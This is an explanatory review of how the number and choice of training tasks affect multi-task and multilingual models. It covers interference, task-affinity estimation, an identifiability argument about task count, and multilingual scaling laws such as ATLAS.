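Dilution could explain the trend, since a small dataset split among five tasks may leave too few examples to learn each one, while a larger dataset still leaves enough. Siboni and Rostami suggest instead that the average effect of adding a task changes with the budget, and that the number of tasks has no effect of its own.

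These results don't measure interference directly, because every model is tested on all five tasks, including any it wasn't trained on. A model trained on one task is therefore tested on four unseen tasks, while a model trained on all five has seen every task in the test. This should favour large mixtures, which makes it more surprising that training on three tasks gave better results than training on five.

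Luck may partly explain this. There are ten ways to choose three tasks out of five but only one way to choose all five, so comparing the best mixture of each size gives three-task mixtures more chances to score high by accident.

### A robot that improved with more tasks

The most favourable result for training on many tasks comes from robotics. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (May 2026) fine-tuned all 4 billion parameters of a model on 5, 10 and 19 tasks, starting from the same pretrained checkpoint each time. The robot attempted each task ten times and earned points for each stage it completed, up to 100.

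| Task | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup grasping | 82 | 82 | 91 | 81 |
| Package sorting | – | 50.8 | 50.75 | 82.75 |
| Block sorting | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch pressing | – | 70 | 53 | 76 |
| Flower arranging | – | 67 | 79 | 79 |
| Average of the five | – | 73.96 | 74.75 | 83.75 |

The average score on the five shared tasks rose by almost 10 points, and about two-thirds of this gain came from package sorting. The average on the other four tasks rose from 79.75 to 84, even though block sorting already had a perfect score.

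The average for the five harder tasks that joined at K = 10 barely changed when the mixture grew to 19 tasks, going from 45.2 to 45.8. Charger plugging rose from 24 to 35, while number ordering fell from 66 to 59. So the gain was mostly limited to a few tasks, but the nine extra tasks did no general harm.

With only ten attempts per task, scores can also vary a lot by chance. Before any fine-tuning, the package sorting score was 68.75 at one pretraining checkpoint and 48.5 at the next one tested. The switch pressing score fell by 17 points and then rose by 23 as the fine-tuning mixture grew. Differences of this size make it hard to conclude much from the jump in package sorting, which accounts for most of the headline result.

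Cup grasping is the only task with a single-task baseline. Its interference was 0 at K = 5, −9 at K = 10 and 1 at K = 19, so it showed no trend as K increased.

Every task also kept its six passes through the data, so if the tasks have similar amounts of data, the 19-task run took about 3.8 times as many steps as the 5-task run. The developers think the new tasks filled gaps in shared skills such as approaching, grasping and placing. That is plausible, but the model may have improved just because it trained for longer. Training on the original five tasks for about 23 passes would help separate the two explanations, although repeating the same data might cause overfitting.

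### A small model that got worse with more languages

Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, found nearly the opposite. The study trained a model with 1.49 million parameters from random weights instead of fine-tuning a pretrained one. Each task was a language in which the model had to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard words and leave the other words alone.

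Rahbar trained this model on random sets of 1 to 12 languages, in 390 runs, and scored it with the error reduction rate:

(accuracy − accuracy of copying)/(1 − accuracy of copying).

If 10% of words need changing, copying the input is 90% accurate, and a model with 93% accuracy scores 0.3. A model that introduces more errors than it fixes gets a negative score.

The average score over ten languages was 0.312 when the model trained on each language alone. It peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell about 40% from that peak, to 0.191, with all 12. Nine of the ten languages scored lower in the full mixture than alone. English fell from 0.384 to 0.088 and Dutch from 0.464 to 0.164.

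The ten-language average leaves out Spanish and Italian, whose results differed from the rest. The model did worse than copying on both at every K, but adding languages raised its scores. Spanish rose from −0.847 alone to −0.451 with 12 languages, and Italian from −0.614 to −0.304. Their training data has the fewest words that need changing, about 550 for Spanish and 920 for Italian, so the model may have had too few examples to learn from. With both languages included, the average still falls by 45% from its peak at four languages.

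In the main runs, each language kept all its data, so the total grew as languages were added. When Rahbar repeated the experiment with the total held fixed, the fall from the peak grew from about 40% to about 52%. The extra data therefore reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Rahbar attributes the remaining decline to using one small model for many languages.

That cost may include undertraining. Even the main runs were limited to 8,000 steps of 256 words each, which allows about 58 passes through the English data when training on English alone, but only about 7 through the combined data of all 12 languages. Training could stop earlier if the development score stopped improving, so the limit may not have mattered in every run. Rahbar acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of lower exposure per language from the effects of limited capacity or interference.

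Another possible cause, which a larger model wouldn't fix, is that the input doesn't identify the language. The model processes one word at a time, and its vocabulary contains only characters and symbols for start, end and padding. An English "u" should often become "you", but "u" is already a standard word in Dutch, Croatian and Serbian, so the model can't determine whether to change it.

The tasks are then incompatible, and the model will tend to favor the language with more examples. Croatian and Serbian, which are closely related and together supply about 39% of the combined data, lost little in the full mixture. Croatian fell from 0.219 alone to 0.196, and Serbian from 0.259 to 0.252. These results don't prove that ambiguous words caused the losses in the other languages, but adding a language marker would be an easy way to test this.

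### Why the signs differ

The table compares the studies. All of them used joint training, so their curves don't show what happens when separately trained adapters are averaged, where performance can collapse for other reasons.

| Study | Training and model size | Budget as K grows | Range of K | Effect of more tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 137 billion | Each new group adds data | 1 to 7 groups | Unseen tasks improve |
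| Aribandi and colleagues, task sets | Pretraining, then fine-tuning, 220 million | Fixed number of steps | 30 to 80 | Final score improves with large batches |
| Aribandi and colleagues, family pairs | Fine-tuning, 220 million | Compared both ways | 3 and 6 datasets | Trained tasks get worse in 21 of 56 cases with a fixed per-task budget, 38 with a fixed total |
| Longpre and colleagues | Fine-tuning, up to 11 billion | Each task's share shrinks | 8 to 1,873 | Trained tasks improve until about 200, then get worse; unseen tasks improve |
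| Jung and Jung | Fine-tuning at small scale | Four data budgets | 1 to 5 | Best number of tasks grows with the budget |
| *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* | Fine-tuning, 4 billion | Fixed per-task budget | 5 to 19 | Shared trained tasks improve |
| Rahbar | From scratch, 1.49 million | Fixed data per language, then fixed total | 1 to 12 languages | Most trained languages get worse after the first few |

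Some of the disagreement comes from comparing results on trained tasks with results on unseen ones. A broad mixture teaches the model to follow unfamiliar instructions, and adding tasks can't reduce the training an unseen task gets, because it gets none. Over the same range of K, Longpre's models got better at MMLU, which was unseen, and worse at their trained tasks.

Budget explains some of the remaining differences between results. Changing it reversed the sign of 17 of Aribandi's 56 comparisons, and the robot's gains came with a budget that grew with each added task. But budget can't explain the whole difference between the results for the robot and those for Rahbar's languages, because performance on the languages also fell when each one kept its own data.

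Model size and pretraining are more likely explanations for the difference between the robot model and Rahbar's. The robot model has about 2,700 times as many parameters, and it had already learned to process images, follow instructions and control movement before fine-tuning, whereas Rahbar's model had to learn everything from the mixture. Longpre's larger models also peaked at a higher number of tasks and lost less performance after that, as expected if spare capacity delays interference.

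The tasks differ just as much. Many of the robot's tasks involve grasping an object and putting it somewhere, so training on one can help with another, and the instruction states which task to do. In Rahbar's experiment, an answer that is correct in one language can be wrong in another. A model trained on 19 robot tasks with contradictory goals and no instructions might do badly at any size.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Such an experiment would take the same set of fine-tuning tasks, train on several values of K under both budgets and at several model sizes, and include a specialist for every task. It would also need many random sets of tasks at each K, because adding a task changes which tasks are in the mixture as well as how many. None of the fine-tuning experiments here provides a formula in K. ATLAS, a study of languages in pretraining, comes closer to one.

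## Does the number of tasks matter, or which tasks they are?

A plot of scores against K doesn't show whether a change comes from the number of tasks or from the particular tasks added. In Jung and Jung, adding creative writing to the mixture hurt programming performance. On such a plot, that drop would look like an effect of having more tasks, even though a different choice of tasks at the same K might have avoided it.

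This question first came up in practice, when researchers had several tasks but enough compute for only a few networks, and wanted to know which tasks should share a network.

### All 31 combinations of five vision tasks

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) used joint training on every combination of five tasks, which was feasible because there are only 31. The tasks, all performed on images of building interiors, were labelling objects, estimating depth, finding the direction each surface faces (its normal), detecting keypoints, and detecting edges. All five used the same images, so adding a task didn't take training images away from the others.

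In a small network, joint training raised the average loss above that of single-task networks of the same size, by 7.6% with two tasks, 7.2% with three, 10.7% with four and 19.0% with all five. Each figure is an average over every combination of that many tasks, so it doesn't depend on which tasks were added first.

The differences between partners were larger still. Compared with having a half-size network of its own, edge detection did 34.6% worse when it shared the network with object labelling and 12.3% better when it shared with surface normals. Its partners changed in the opposite direction, with object labelling doing 3.1% better and surface normals 4.4% worse.

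The pattern also changed in a larger network, where pairwise effects had almost no correlation with those in the small one (r = 0.08). The joint-training effects had weak negative correlations (−0.12 to −0.24) with published measurements of transfer learning, where a network learns one task and then adapts to another. A task that helps when learned before another may therefore not help when learned alongside it.

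### Estimating a combination without training it

Ten tasks have 1,023 combinations and 20 have more than a million, so later work looked for shortcuts. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, trained all the tasks jointly once and took measurements along the way. At regular intervals they took a trial step on task i alone, recorded how much it changed task j's loss, and undid the step. The affinity of i for j is

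1 − (task j's loss after the step)/(task j's loss before it).

If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the affinity is 0.05. Fifty and colleagues averaged these values over training and scored larger groups by averaging the affinities of the pairs in them.

For a small step, the affinity is roughly η⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ divided by task j's loss. Swapping i and j changes only the divisor, so the affinities in the two directions can differ in size at any one step, but they have the same sign unless curvature matters. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding cases where one task helps another but is hurt by it.

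Splitting five vision tasks into groups gave a total test loss 10.0% lower than training all five jointly and 1.5% lower than training each alone. But the best groups depended on the training settings. On nine face attributes, the groups that were best at twice the normal learning rate were 1.2 to 3.2% less accurate at the normal rate.

Averaging pairwise scores also misses any effect that appears only when three or more tasks are trained together. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes such scores as stable across runs but biased, because they are effectively a linear approximation.

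Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, instead modelled how whole sets of source tasks affect a target task. They drew random sets of sources, trained each set jointly with the target, and fitted a linear regression that gives every source a score. The sum of a set's scores predicts the target's loss, even for sets they hadn't trained. In one test, each task was to predict people's incomes in a different US state, with one state as the target and 50 as sources. The regression predicted whether a set would help or harm the target with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. It needed at most about eight training runs per source.

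However, every set in that test had five sources, so the scores can rank sources, but the data don't show what effect adding a sixth would have.

Linear scores also leave out interactions between tasks. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) added these interactions to the regression, and the resulting estimates correlated 25% better with the effect of removing each task and retraining.

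### Eight task types from one set of papers

In most of the language studies, each task is a separate dataset, so the tasks differ in subject matter as well as in the kind of work. Siboni and Rostami reduced the differences in subject matter by generating eight kinds of task from the same 110 neuroscience papers. The model had to fill in blanks, answer two kinds of multiple-choice question, match terms, give definitions, explain causes, criticise methods, and answer multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence.

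Their 751 LoRA runs used Mistral-24B and five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each run divided 6,000 examples equally among the chosen task types, then tested the model on a type withheld from training. In the main experiments, the number of training types, K, ranged from 1 to 6. The three main conditions were Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B on the neuroscience papers, and Qwen3-32B on a second corpus of cancer abstracts from PubMed.

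For each target, they fitted

accuracy = μ + Σ βₛzₛ + error,

where zₛ is 1 if type s is in the mixture and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient βₛ is the change in accuracy from adding that type, and μ is a baseline. This is an additive model: definitions count for the same amount whatever else is in the mixture.

Siboni and Rostami then subtracted the mean coefficient from each one. A published effect is therefore the change when a type replaces an average type. These are the effects on multi-hop accuracy for Qwen3-32B:

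| Type in the mixture | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.27 |
| Causal explanations | +2.55 |
| Filling in blanks | +1.27 |
| Matching terms | +0.75 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.03 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.09 |
| Critiques of methods | −9.72 |

The subtracted mean was −0.17, so adding definitions to a mixture raised multi-hop accuracy by about 5.1 points, and adding critiques lowered it by about 9.9. The average effect across types was close to zero only because the loss from critiques offset the combined gain from the others.

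### Help in one direction only

In the opposite direction, multi-hop questions did nothing for definitions. Adding them lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points.

Such asymmetry was common. Among the 28 pairs of types, the effects in the two directions clearly differed in 14 pairs for Qwen3-32B, 13 for Mistral-24B and 9 on the PubMed abstracts. They clearly had opposite signs in 3, 4 and 0 pairs, respectively.

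Opposite signs don't always mean that one type did harm, because the published effects are relative to an average type. In one of the three Qwen pairs, critiques had an effect of −2.37 on causal explanations, but the average type raised accuracy there by 2.40, so adding critiques left accuracy practically unchanged. In the other two pairs, one type raised accuracy and the other lowered it.

Critiques and multi-hop questions lowered each other's accuracy, a small example of what *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls a negative clique.

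Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, found a similar imbalance by fine-tuning nine models on one source at a time. Training on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, helped other tasks the most, but TruthfulQA was also the task most easily harmed. When they tested a model on a different task in the same language, its score fell by at least one point in 11.4% of cases.

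A symmetric similarity score can't represent these differences between directions. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka et al., 2026) computes an affinity for every pair among 309 instruction tasks by averaging the two directions. Averaging +5.1 and −1.9 this way would make definitions and multi-hop questions appear to help each other slightly, by 1.6. However, the paper uses affinity partly to avoid spending the budget on near-duplicates, and direction matters less for that.

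### Why the count can't have its own effect in this model

Siboni and Rostami proved that we can't determine whether the number of tasks, K, matters beyond the particular tasks by adding a term γK to the additive model and estimating γ.

Each zₛ is 1 for a task in the mixture and 0 otherwise, so the sum of all the zₛ is K. Now add any number c to every task's effect and subtract c from the effect of the count:

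Σ(βₛ + c)zₛ + (γ − c)K = Σβₛzₛ + cK + γK − cK = Σβₛzₛ + γK.

Every prediction stays the same, so no amount of data can determine γ.

For example, suppose three tasks, A, B and C, have effects of +3, 0 and −3 on a baseline of 20, and each task in the mixture adds a bonus of 1. This is version 1. Adding c = 1 to each effect and subtracting it from the bonus gives version 2, where the effects are +4, +1 and −2 and the number of tasks has no effect. Using c = 3 instead gives version 3, where the effects are +6, +3 and 0 and each task carries a penalty of 2. All three versions give the same score for any mixture of these tasks.

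| Mixture | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 + 3 + 1 | 20 + 4 | 20 + 6 − 2 | 24 |
| B | 20 + 0 + 1 | 20 + 1 | 20 + 3 − 2 | 21 |
| C | 20 − 3 + 1 | 20 − 2 | 20 + 0 − 2 | 18 |
| A, B | 20 + 3 + 2 | 20 + 5 | 20 + 9 − 4 | 25 |
| A, C | 20 + 0 + 2 | 20 + 2 | 20 + 6 − 4 | 22 |
| B, C | 20 − 3 + 2 | 20 − 1 | 20 + 3 − 4 | 19 |
| A, B, C | 20 + 0 + 3 | 20 + 3 | 20 + 9 − 6 | 23 |

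These accuracies are consistent with the number of tasks itself helping, hurting or having no effect. They do determine the total change from adding a given task and the differences between tasks, such as task A adding 3 points more than task B.

Plotting accuracy against K alone hides the differences between tasks. If every task appears equally often at each K, the slope equals the mean effect of adding a task. Here, the average accuracy is 21 with one task, 22 with two and 23 with three, so the slope is 1, the mean of the three effects (+4, +1 and −2). A positive slope doesn't justify adding C, which lowers accuracy in every mixture it joins.

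The same numbers show why the order of adding tasks matters so much. Starting with the best task gives 24, 25 and 23 for one, two and three tasks, so the result peaks at two. Starting with the worst gives 18, 19 and 23, so the result keeps rising.

### How much the count predicted

Even with the lemma, we can still fit two separate models, one with only the task types and one with only K, and compare their predictions. Siboni and Rostami did this for mixtures they had left out of the fit. The table shows the share of the variation in a target's accuracy that each model explained.

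| Condition | Which types are present | Number of types, linear |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | 0.768 | 0.114 |
| Mistral-24B, neuroscience | 0.746 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-32B, PubMed | 0.557 | 0.153 |

The comparison is uneven because the model based on types has seven coefficients per target and the model based on the count has one. But needless coefficients make predictions for left-out mixtures worse, and fitting a curve to the count or a separate value for each K also made the count model's predictions worse. Adding interactions between pairs of types raised the neuroscience figures to 0.840 and 0.849 and lowered the PubMed figure to 0.522, so the additive model misses some of what can be predicted, but not most of it.

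Multi-hop questions show that the number of task types can be misleading. With Qwen3-32B, average accuracy rose from 24.7% with one type in the mixture to 32.1% with six, then fell to 22.0% with all seven, although the earlier trend suggested a small gain. The only six-type mixture without multi-hop questions also lacked critiques, which were the seventh type.

### What a law in K could still describe

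Siboni and Rostami conclude that accuracy can be predicted from which tasks are added but not from how many. The lemma supports only the narrower claim that the number of tasks, K, has no separately identifiable effect when each task is free to have its own. It does not rule out a law relating average performance to K.

If we specify a population of tasks, draw K of them at random many times, train on each draw and average the results, that average is a well-defined function of K. In the three-task example it is 20 + K, whichever version of the effects we use. Standley and colleagues' averages for one to five tasks are measurements of this kind, although for a population of only five.

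If task effects are additive, the average changes linearly with the number of tasks. A curve, such as a performance loss that grows with the number of pairs, requires interactions between tasks. The lemma also applies to these pairs. A mixture of K tasks contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a curved effect of the count is indistinguishable from a constant added to every pair's interaction, and both descriptions predict the same average.

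Such a law would hold only for the stated population, which is a serious restriction. If we drop critiques, one of the seven task types in Siboni and Rostami's pool, and keep the other fitted effects, the average effect of a type on multi-hop accuracy changes from −0.17 to about +1.45. Whether adding tasks helps on average therefore depends on whether the pool includes that one type.

The law would also be little help in predicting the accuracy of any single mixture. Based on the effects in the table for Qwen3-32B, going from one random type to three lowers expected multi-hop accuracy by only 0.3 points, but accuracy across the possible three-type mixtures has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The average might be useful to an organisation planning for hundreds of unknown future tasks, but the support desk already knows its ten tasks and would do better to test those.

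### Choosing a mixture from the measured effects

Siboni and Rostami used their measurements to choose which types to train on, keeping each type whose coefficient was positive before they subtracted the mean. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, they dropped critiques and both kinds of multiple choice. Before running the comparison, they recorded a predicted gain of 9.9 points over training on all seven types. The actual gain was 11.9 points, from 22% to 34%.

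Over eight such tests, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for predicting no change and 9.3 for extending the trend in K. Extending the trend did worst because every chosen mixture had fewer types than the full one, so it predicted losses, but six of the eight mixtures brought gains.

The effects also carried over between models much better than Standley and colleagues' did. Maps of effects fitted at four smaller Qwen3 sizes correlated with the 32-billion-parameter map at 0.76 to 0.92, and mixtures chosen with the largest model beat the full mixture in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller ones. This may be because related pretrained models start with similar features. Agreement with the PubMed map was much weaker, at 0.28 and 0.55, though that corpus had less training data and far fewer test questions.

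These gains are for one target at a time. On the other task types, the chosen mixtures scored an average of 2.4 points lower than the full mixture. A team that needs one model for all task types would have to weigh that loss against the gain.

### Withheld targets, shifting doses and automatic scores

No human checked the answers in these experiments. An open-ended answer counted as correct if its numerical similarity to a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini exceeded 0.85. Training on a type could therefore raise scores by making the model write more like the reference. When Siboni and Rostami looked only at one-sentence answers, six of the eight effects kept their sign, and the two largest were nearly unchanged.

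Dropping critiques removes a harmful influence, but because the total budget is fixed, it also gives the model more examples of every other type. Runs with a constant number of examples per type would separate these two effects, but there weren't any.

Training order also matters. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on the same definitions and critiques, one block at a time. Multi-hop accuracy was 9.6 points higher with definitions last than with critiques last. The map had predicted this, but its predictions about order held for only one of the five pairs of types meant to test them.

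The biggest limit of this result for the conjecture about interference is that the training mixture never included the target task. The 9.7-point effect of critiques is therefore transfer to a new task, not interference (S − J). Critiques might, for example, push the model towards a style of answer that even a modest number of multi-hop examples in the mixture would correct.

Studies that do train on the target find that training on a pair of tasks often hurts performance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B jointly on every pair of ten language tasks. Of the 45 pairs, 20 did worse than single-task models with full fine-tuning, 27 with LoRA, and 33 with QLoRA, which compresses the frozen model to 4 bits per parameter. So the training method matters as well as the choice of tasks, though these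 counts don't show how large the losses were.

Effects measured on single tasks may not carry over to joint training either. Wu (2026), in *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping*, divided five kinds of mathematics and two kinds of programming among four LoRA adapters. Wu trained on each kind alone, measured the change on all seven, and used an additive model to choose the groups. The model predicted that these groups would score 0.9 to 2.0 points higher than groups based on subject labels, depending on how requests reach the adapters. But they scored 2.4 points lower than the label groups, and only 0.1 points higher than giving every adapter an equal share of all seven kinds.

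Wu trained each grouping only once, and the starting point, amount of data and test questions all changed between the measurements and the final comparison, so the cause of the failure is unclear. Siboni and Rostami fitted their effects to whole mixtures and then predicted other mixtures with the same budget, which requires less extrapolation.

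## Has a scaling law in the number of tasks been fitted?

Researchers have fitted a scaling law in K, the number of tasks, for multilingual pretraining, where each language counts as a task. Languages suit this because one collection of web text can supply hundreds of them. The model also predicts the next token in every language, so the same loss can be used for all of them. Fine-tuning tasks such as labelling intents and summarising conversations are scored with different metrics, which are hard to average.

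Researchers studying multilingual models also had a known problem to explain, the "curse of multilinguality", in which a fixed-size model performs worse as its training covers more languages. *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which languages with little text gain from the others at first, while languages with a lot of text usually lose. Beyond some number of languages, they all lose.

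### From two language pairs to three

An earlier law described how two translation tasks share a model. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained over 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, excluding word embeddings. They used enough data and trained for long enough that model size was the main limit on performance. Most of the models learned two language pairs, such as English to German and English to Chinese, and the share of training given to one pair, p, ranged from 5% to 95%.

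The loss on each pair followed

L = c(p)/N^α + L∞,

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in model size can remove. Changing the share changed c(p) but had little effect on α or L∞. Doubling the model therefore reduces the removable part of the loss by the same factor, whatever the mixture.

From this, Fernandes and colleagues worked out how much of the model each pair effectively gets. They asked how large a model trained on that pair alone would have to be to reach the same loss. As a fraction of the joint model's size, the answer is

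(c(1)/c(p))^(1/α).

If α is 0.5 and c(p) is twice c(1), for example, the pair effectively gets a quarter of the model.

When the models translated out of English, this fraction was fairly close to p, so the pairs neither helped nor hindered each other much. But a pair with 5% of the training got the equivalent of more than 15% of the model, and more than 30% when translating into English. These small-share figures rest partly on extrapolation, because the largest models hadn't finished learning the rarer pair when training ended.

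The researchers then trained models to translate English into German, French and Chinese. The laws fitted on two language pairs predicted the results for three pairs well. Going from two to three is a small step, but the result suggests that researchers may not have to train a model on every large mixture to predict its results.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) fitted a similar law to pairs of data types, such as speech and text. The law takes the average loss of two separate models, subtracts a constant for how much training on one type can help with the other, and adds a term for competition between them that shrinks with model size and data. It predicted that speech and text would stop competing at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens confirmed this.

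That law doesn't contain K either. Aghajanyan and colleagues say it can be extended to any number of data types, but they fitted only seven pairs. If the extension used a separate interaction for every pair, it would need 21 sets of constants for their seven data types.

### A formula with K in it

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) included the number of languages as a variable in their scaling law. They pretrained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, giving each language in a mixture an equal share of the training. They also included models trained on one or two languages in the fit.

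For the loss on any one language, they fitted

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β.

K is the number of languages, N is the model size, and D is the number of training tokens in the language being tested, so the total number of tokens is KD. With K = 1, the formula becomes a standard scaling law in model size and data.

The first term, L∞, is again the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are. The second is the loss due to limited model size. If φ is positive, this capacity term grows as languages are added. The third is the loss due to limited data in the tested language. If ψ is negative, this data term shrinks as languages are added, because text in other languages partly makes up for the missing data.

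The fit to all languages gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, with an R² of at least 0.87. Separate fits for eight languages gave similar values. Going from 1 language to 50, with the same model size and the same data per language, multiplies the capacity term by 50^0.11, or 1.54, and the data term by 50^(−0.04), or 0.86. The increase in the capacity term reflects competition between languages for capacity, and the decrease in the data term reflects positive transfer between them.

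### Keeping the loss constant as languages are added

Suppose a team wants to raise the number of languages from K to rK without increasing the loss on any of them. One way is to keep both terms at their old values. For the capacity term, the new model size N′ must satisfy

A(rK)^φ/N′^α = AK^φ/N^α.

Cancelling the common factors gives N′/N = r^(φ/α). The same steps for the data term give D′/D = r^(ψ/β). There are r times as many languages, so the total data grows by a factor of r^(1 + ψ/β). Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times total data, so it grows by a factor of r^(1 + φ/α + ψ/β).

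Other combinations of model size and data also keep the loss constant, but Longpre and colleagues showed that this one needs the least compute if the original model was compute-optimal, meaning that no other split between size and data could reach the same loss with less compute. In a compute-optimal model, the capacity term times α equals the data term times β. The ratio of the two terms therefore doesn't depend on K, so if their sum stays the same, each term does too.

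For four times as many languages, the fit gives the following:

| Quantity | Growth rule | With r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | r^0.24 | 1.4 times |
| Data per language | r^(−0.27) | 32% less |
| Total data | r^0.73 | 2.74 times |
| Training compute | r^0.97 | 3.8 times |

Longpre and colleagues report the compute exponent, 0.97, and the multiples for model size and total data. The other exponents follow from those multiples. For example, a multiple of about 1.4 gives an exponent of 0.24, because 4^0.24 is about 1.4.

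The alternative is to train four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages. That takes four times the original compute, so the joint model saves only about 4% of the compute. It saves a larger share of storage, because it has 1.4 times the original number of parameters, while the separate models together have 4 times as many.

### How much of the curse is dilution?

Longpre and colleagues also directly plotted the penalty for adding languages. It rose steadily with K and was smaller for larger models. But they held the total number of tokens fixed in these comparisons, so the penalty includes dilution.

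We can use the fitted formula to estimate what happens when the number of languages quadruples and the model stays the same size. Longpre and colleagues don't give α and β for this fit, but their other numbers imply values of about 0.45 and 0.15. With these values, the data term in a compute-optimal model is about three times as large as the capacity term. The last two columns of the table give the estimated change in the two terms combined.

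| Budget | Capacity term | Data term | Combined, compute-optimal start | Combined, if the terms start equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data per language | +16% | −5% | 0% | +6% |
| Same total data | +16% | +16% | +16% | +16% |

Under a fixed total budget, the removable loss rises by 16%. Under a fixed per-language budget, a compute-optimal model's loss rises by practically nothing, because a small percentage decrease in the large data term offsets a larger percentage increase in the small capacity term. The capacity term is relatively larger for a small model trained on a lot of data, so that model's loss does rise. This may be why Rahbar's tiny model got worse even when every language kept its data.

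An experiment by Bafna and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained small text encoders on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups, which varied in whether the total amount of data was fixed or growing, whether the languages had equal or realistic shares, and whether the scores covered all the training languages or the same ten each time.

Every measure of quality got worse in four of the eight set-ups. The other four generally kept plenty of data for the languages being tested. In one, the ten tested languages kept all their data while the total number of languages grew to 100, and their scores stayed roughly level. The models had four layers, and the tests measured how well they arranged sentences by meaning, not how well they predicted text, but the result still supports the view that much of the curse comes from giving each language less data.

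### How quickly must the model grow?

For tasks that share nothing, as in the earlier linear example, the model has to grow in proportion to K, which is an exponent of 1 (φ = α). For languages, φ is about a quarter of α, so the exponent is 0.24.

The translation results allow a rough estimate for 20 equally weighted language pairs, each with 5% of the training. For translation out of English, a pair with a 5% share did as well as a single-pair model more than 15% of the joint model's size. So a joint model less than 6.7 times (1/0.15) the size of a single-pair model would be enough to match single-pair models on all 20 pairs.

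| Tasks | Model size for 20 tasks, relative to one | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that share nothing | 20 | 1 |
| Translation out of English (Fernandes and colleagues) | Under 6.7 | Under 0.63 |
| Translation into English (Fernandes and colleagues) | Under 3.3 | Under 0.40 |
| Predicting text in each language (Longpre and colleagues) | 2.1 | 0.24 |

None of these papers makes this comparison, and the translation rows assume that 19 other pairs compete for capacity just as one other pair did. The exponents are therefore rough, but they suggest that tasks with a lot in common need much less extra capacity than unrelated ones.

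In theory, adding languages could require even less extra capacity. Bafna and colleagues studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent pieces of text. They required that each language preserve the same pattern of similarities between meanings, that translations lie closer together than texts with different meanings, and that no two texts be practically indistinguishable. They proved that the number of dimensions needed to meet all three conditions grows only as the logarithm of K, the number of languages.

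The proof builds each embedding from a part that represents the meaning, which is the same in every language, and a short code for the language. The codes must be far enough apart to distinguish the languages, but close enough that translations remain neighbours. The number of dimensions needed to meet these limits grows only logarithmically with the number of languages, and thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

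No arrangement can do better than logarithmic growth, because the K versions of any one meaning must all be distinguishable.

This proves that a good arrangement exists, but doesn't show that training will find it. It also counts only the dimensions of the embedding and leaves out the parameters needed to compute it. It assumes that all languages express the same meanings, related in the same way, so a new language requires only a new code. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that real languages may have concepts of their own, which would need more room in the embedding. Fine-tuning tasks would fit the assumption only if they all needed the same features and differed only in a label. A task such as writing programs usually needs features that labelling intents does not.

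### The choice of languages still matters

The formula treats all languages alike, but Longpre and colleagues also measured how much particular languages help each other. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of one language, then counted how many tokens a bilingual model, trained half on that language and half on another, needed to reach the same loss. If the second language neither helps nor hurts, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, and the transfer score is zero. The score is −0.5 if it needs 105 billion and +0.5 if it needs 63 billion.

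Pairs of languages with the same script had an average score of −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. Sharing a script helped, but the average pair still interfered. There were clear exceptions, such as Spanish with Portuguese and Swedish with Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages.

These negative averages are consistent with the negative ψ in the fitted law. A transfer score combines the benefit of the second language with the harm from sharing capacity with it, while the law separates the two.

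Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, found that language similarity made no clear difference. Combining German with French in one model worked about as well as combining it with Chinese. This may be because every language pair in their study had hundreds of millions of sentences, which leaves little need for data from a related language.

Transfer between languages was also asymmetric. Across all pairs, the score in one direction was almost uncorrelated with the score in the other (r = −0.11). French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi did not. Transfer was fairly symmetric for most pairs that shared both a script and a language family.

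The researchers measured only about 80 to 90 of the 1,444 scores directly. They estimated the rest from experiments that needed less compute, in which they trained a multilingual model further on one language and measured its loss on the others. The estimates matched the measured scores well (R² = 0.85), but the overall figure for asymmetry depends mostly on estimated scores.

Larger models reduced the interference between badly matched languages, while longer training changed the scores little.

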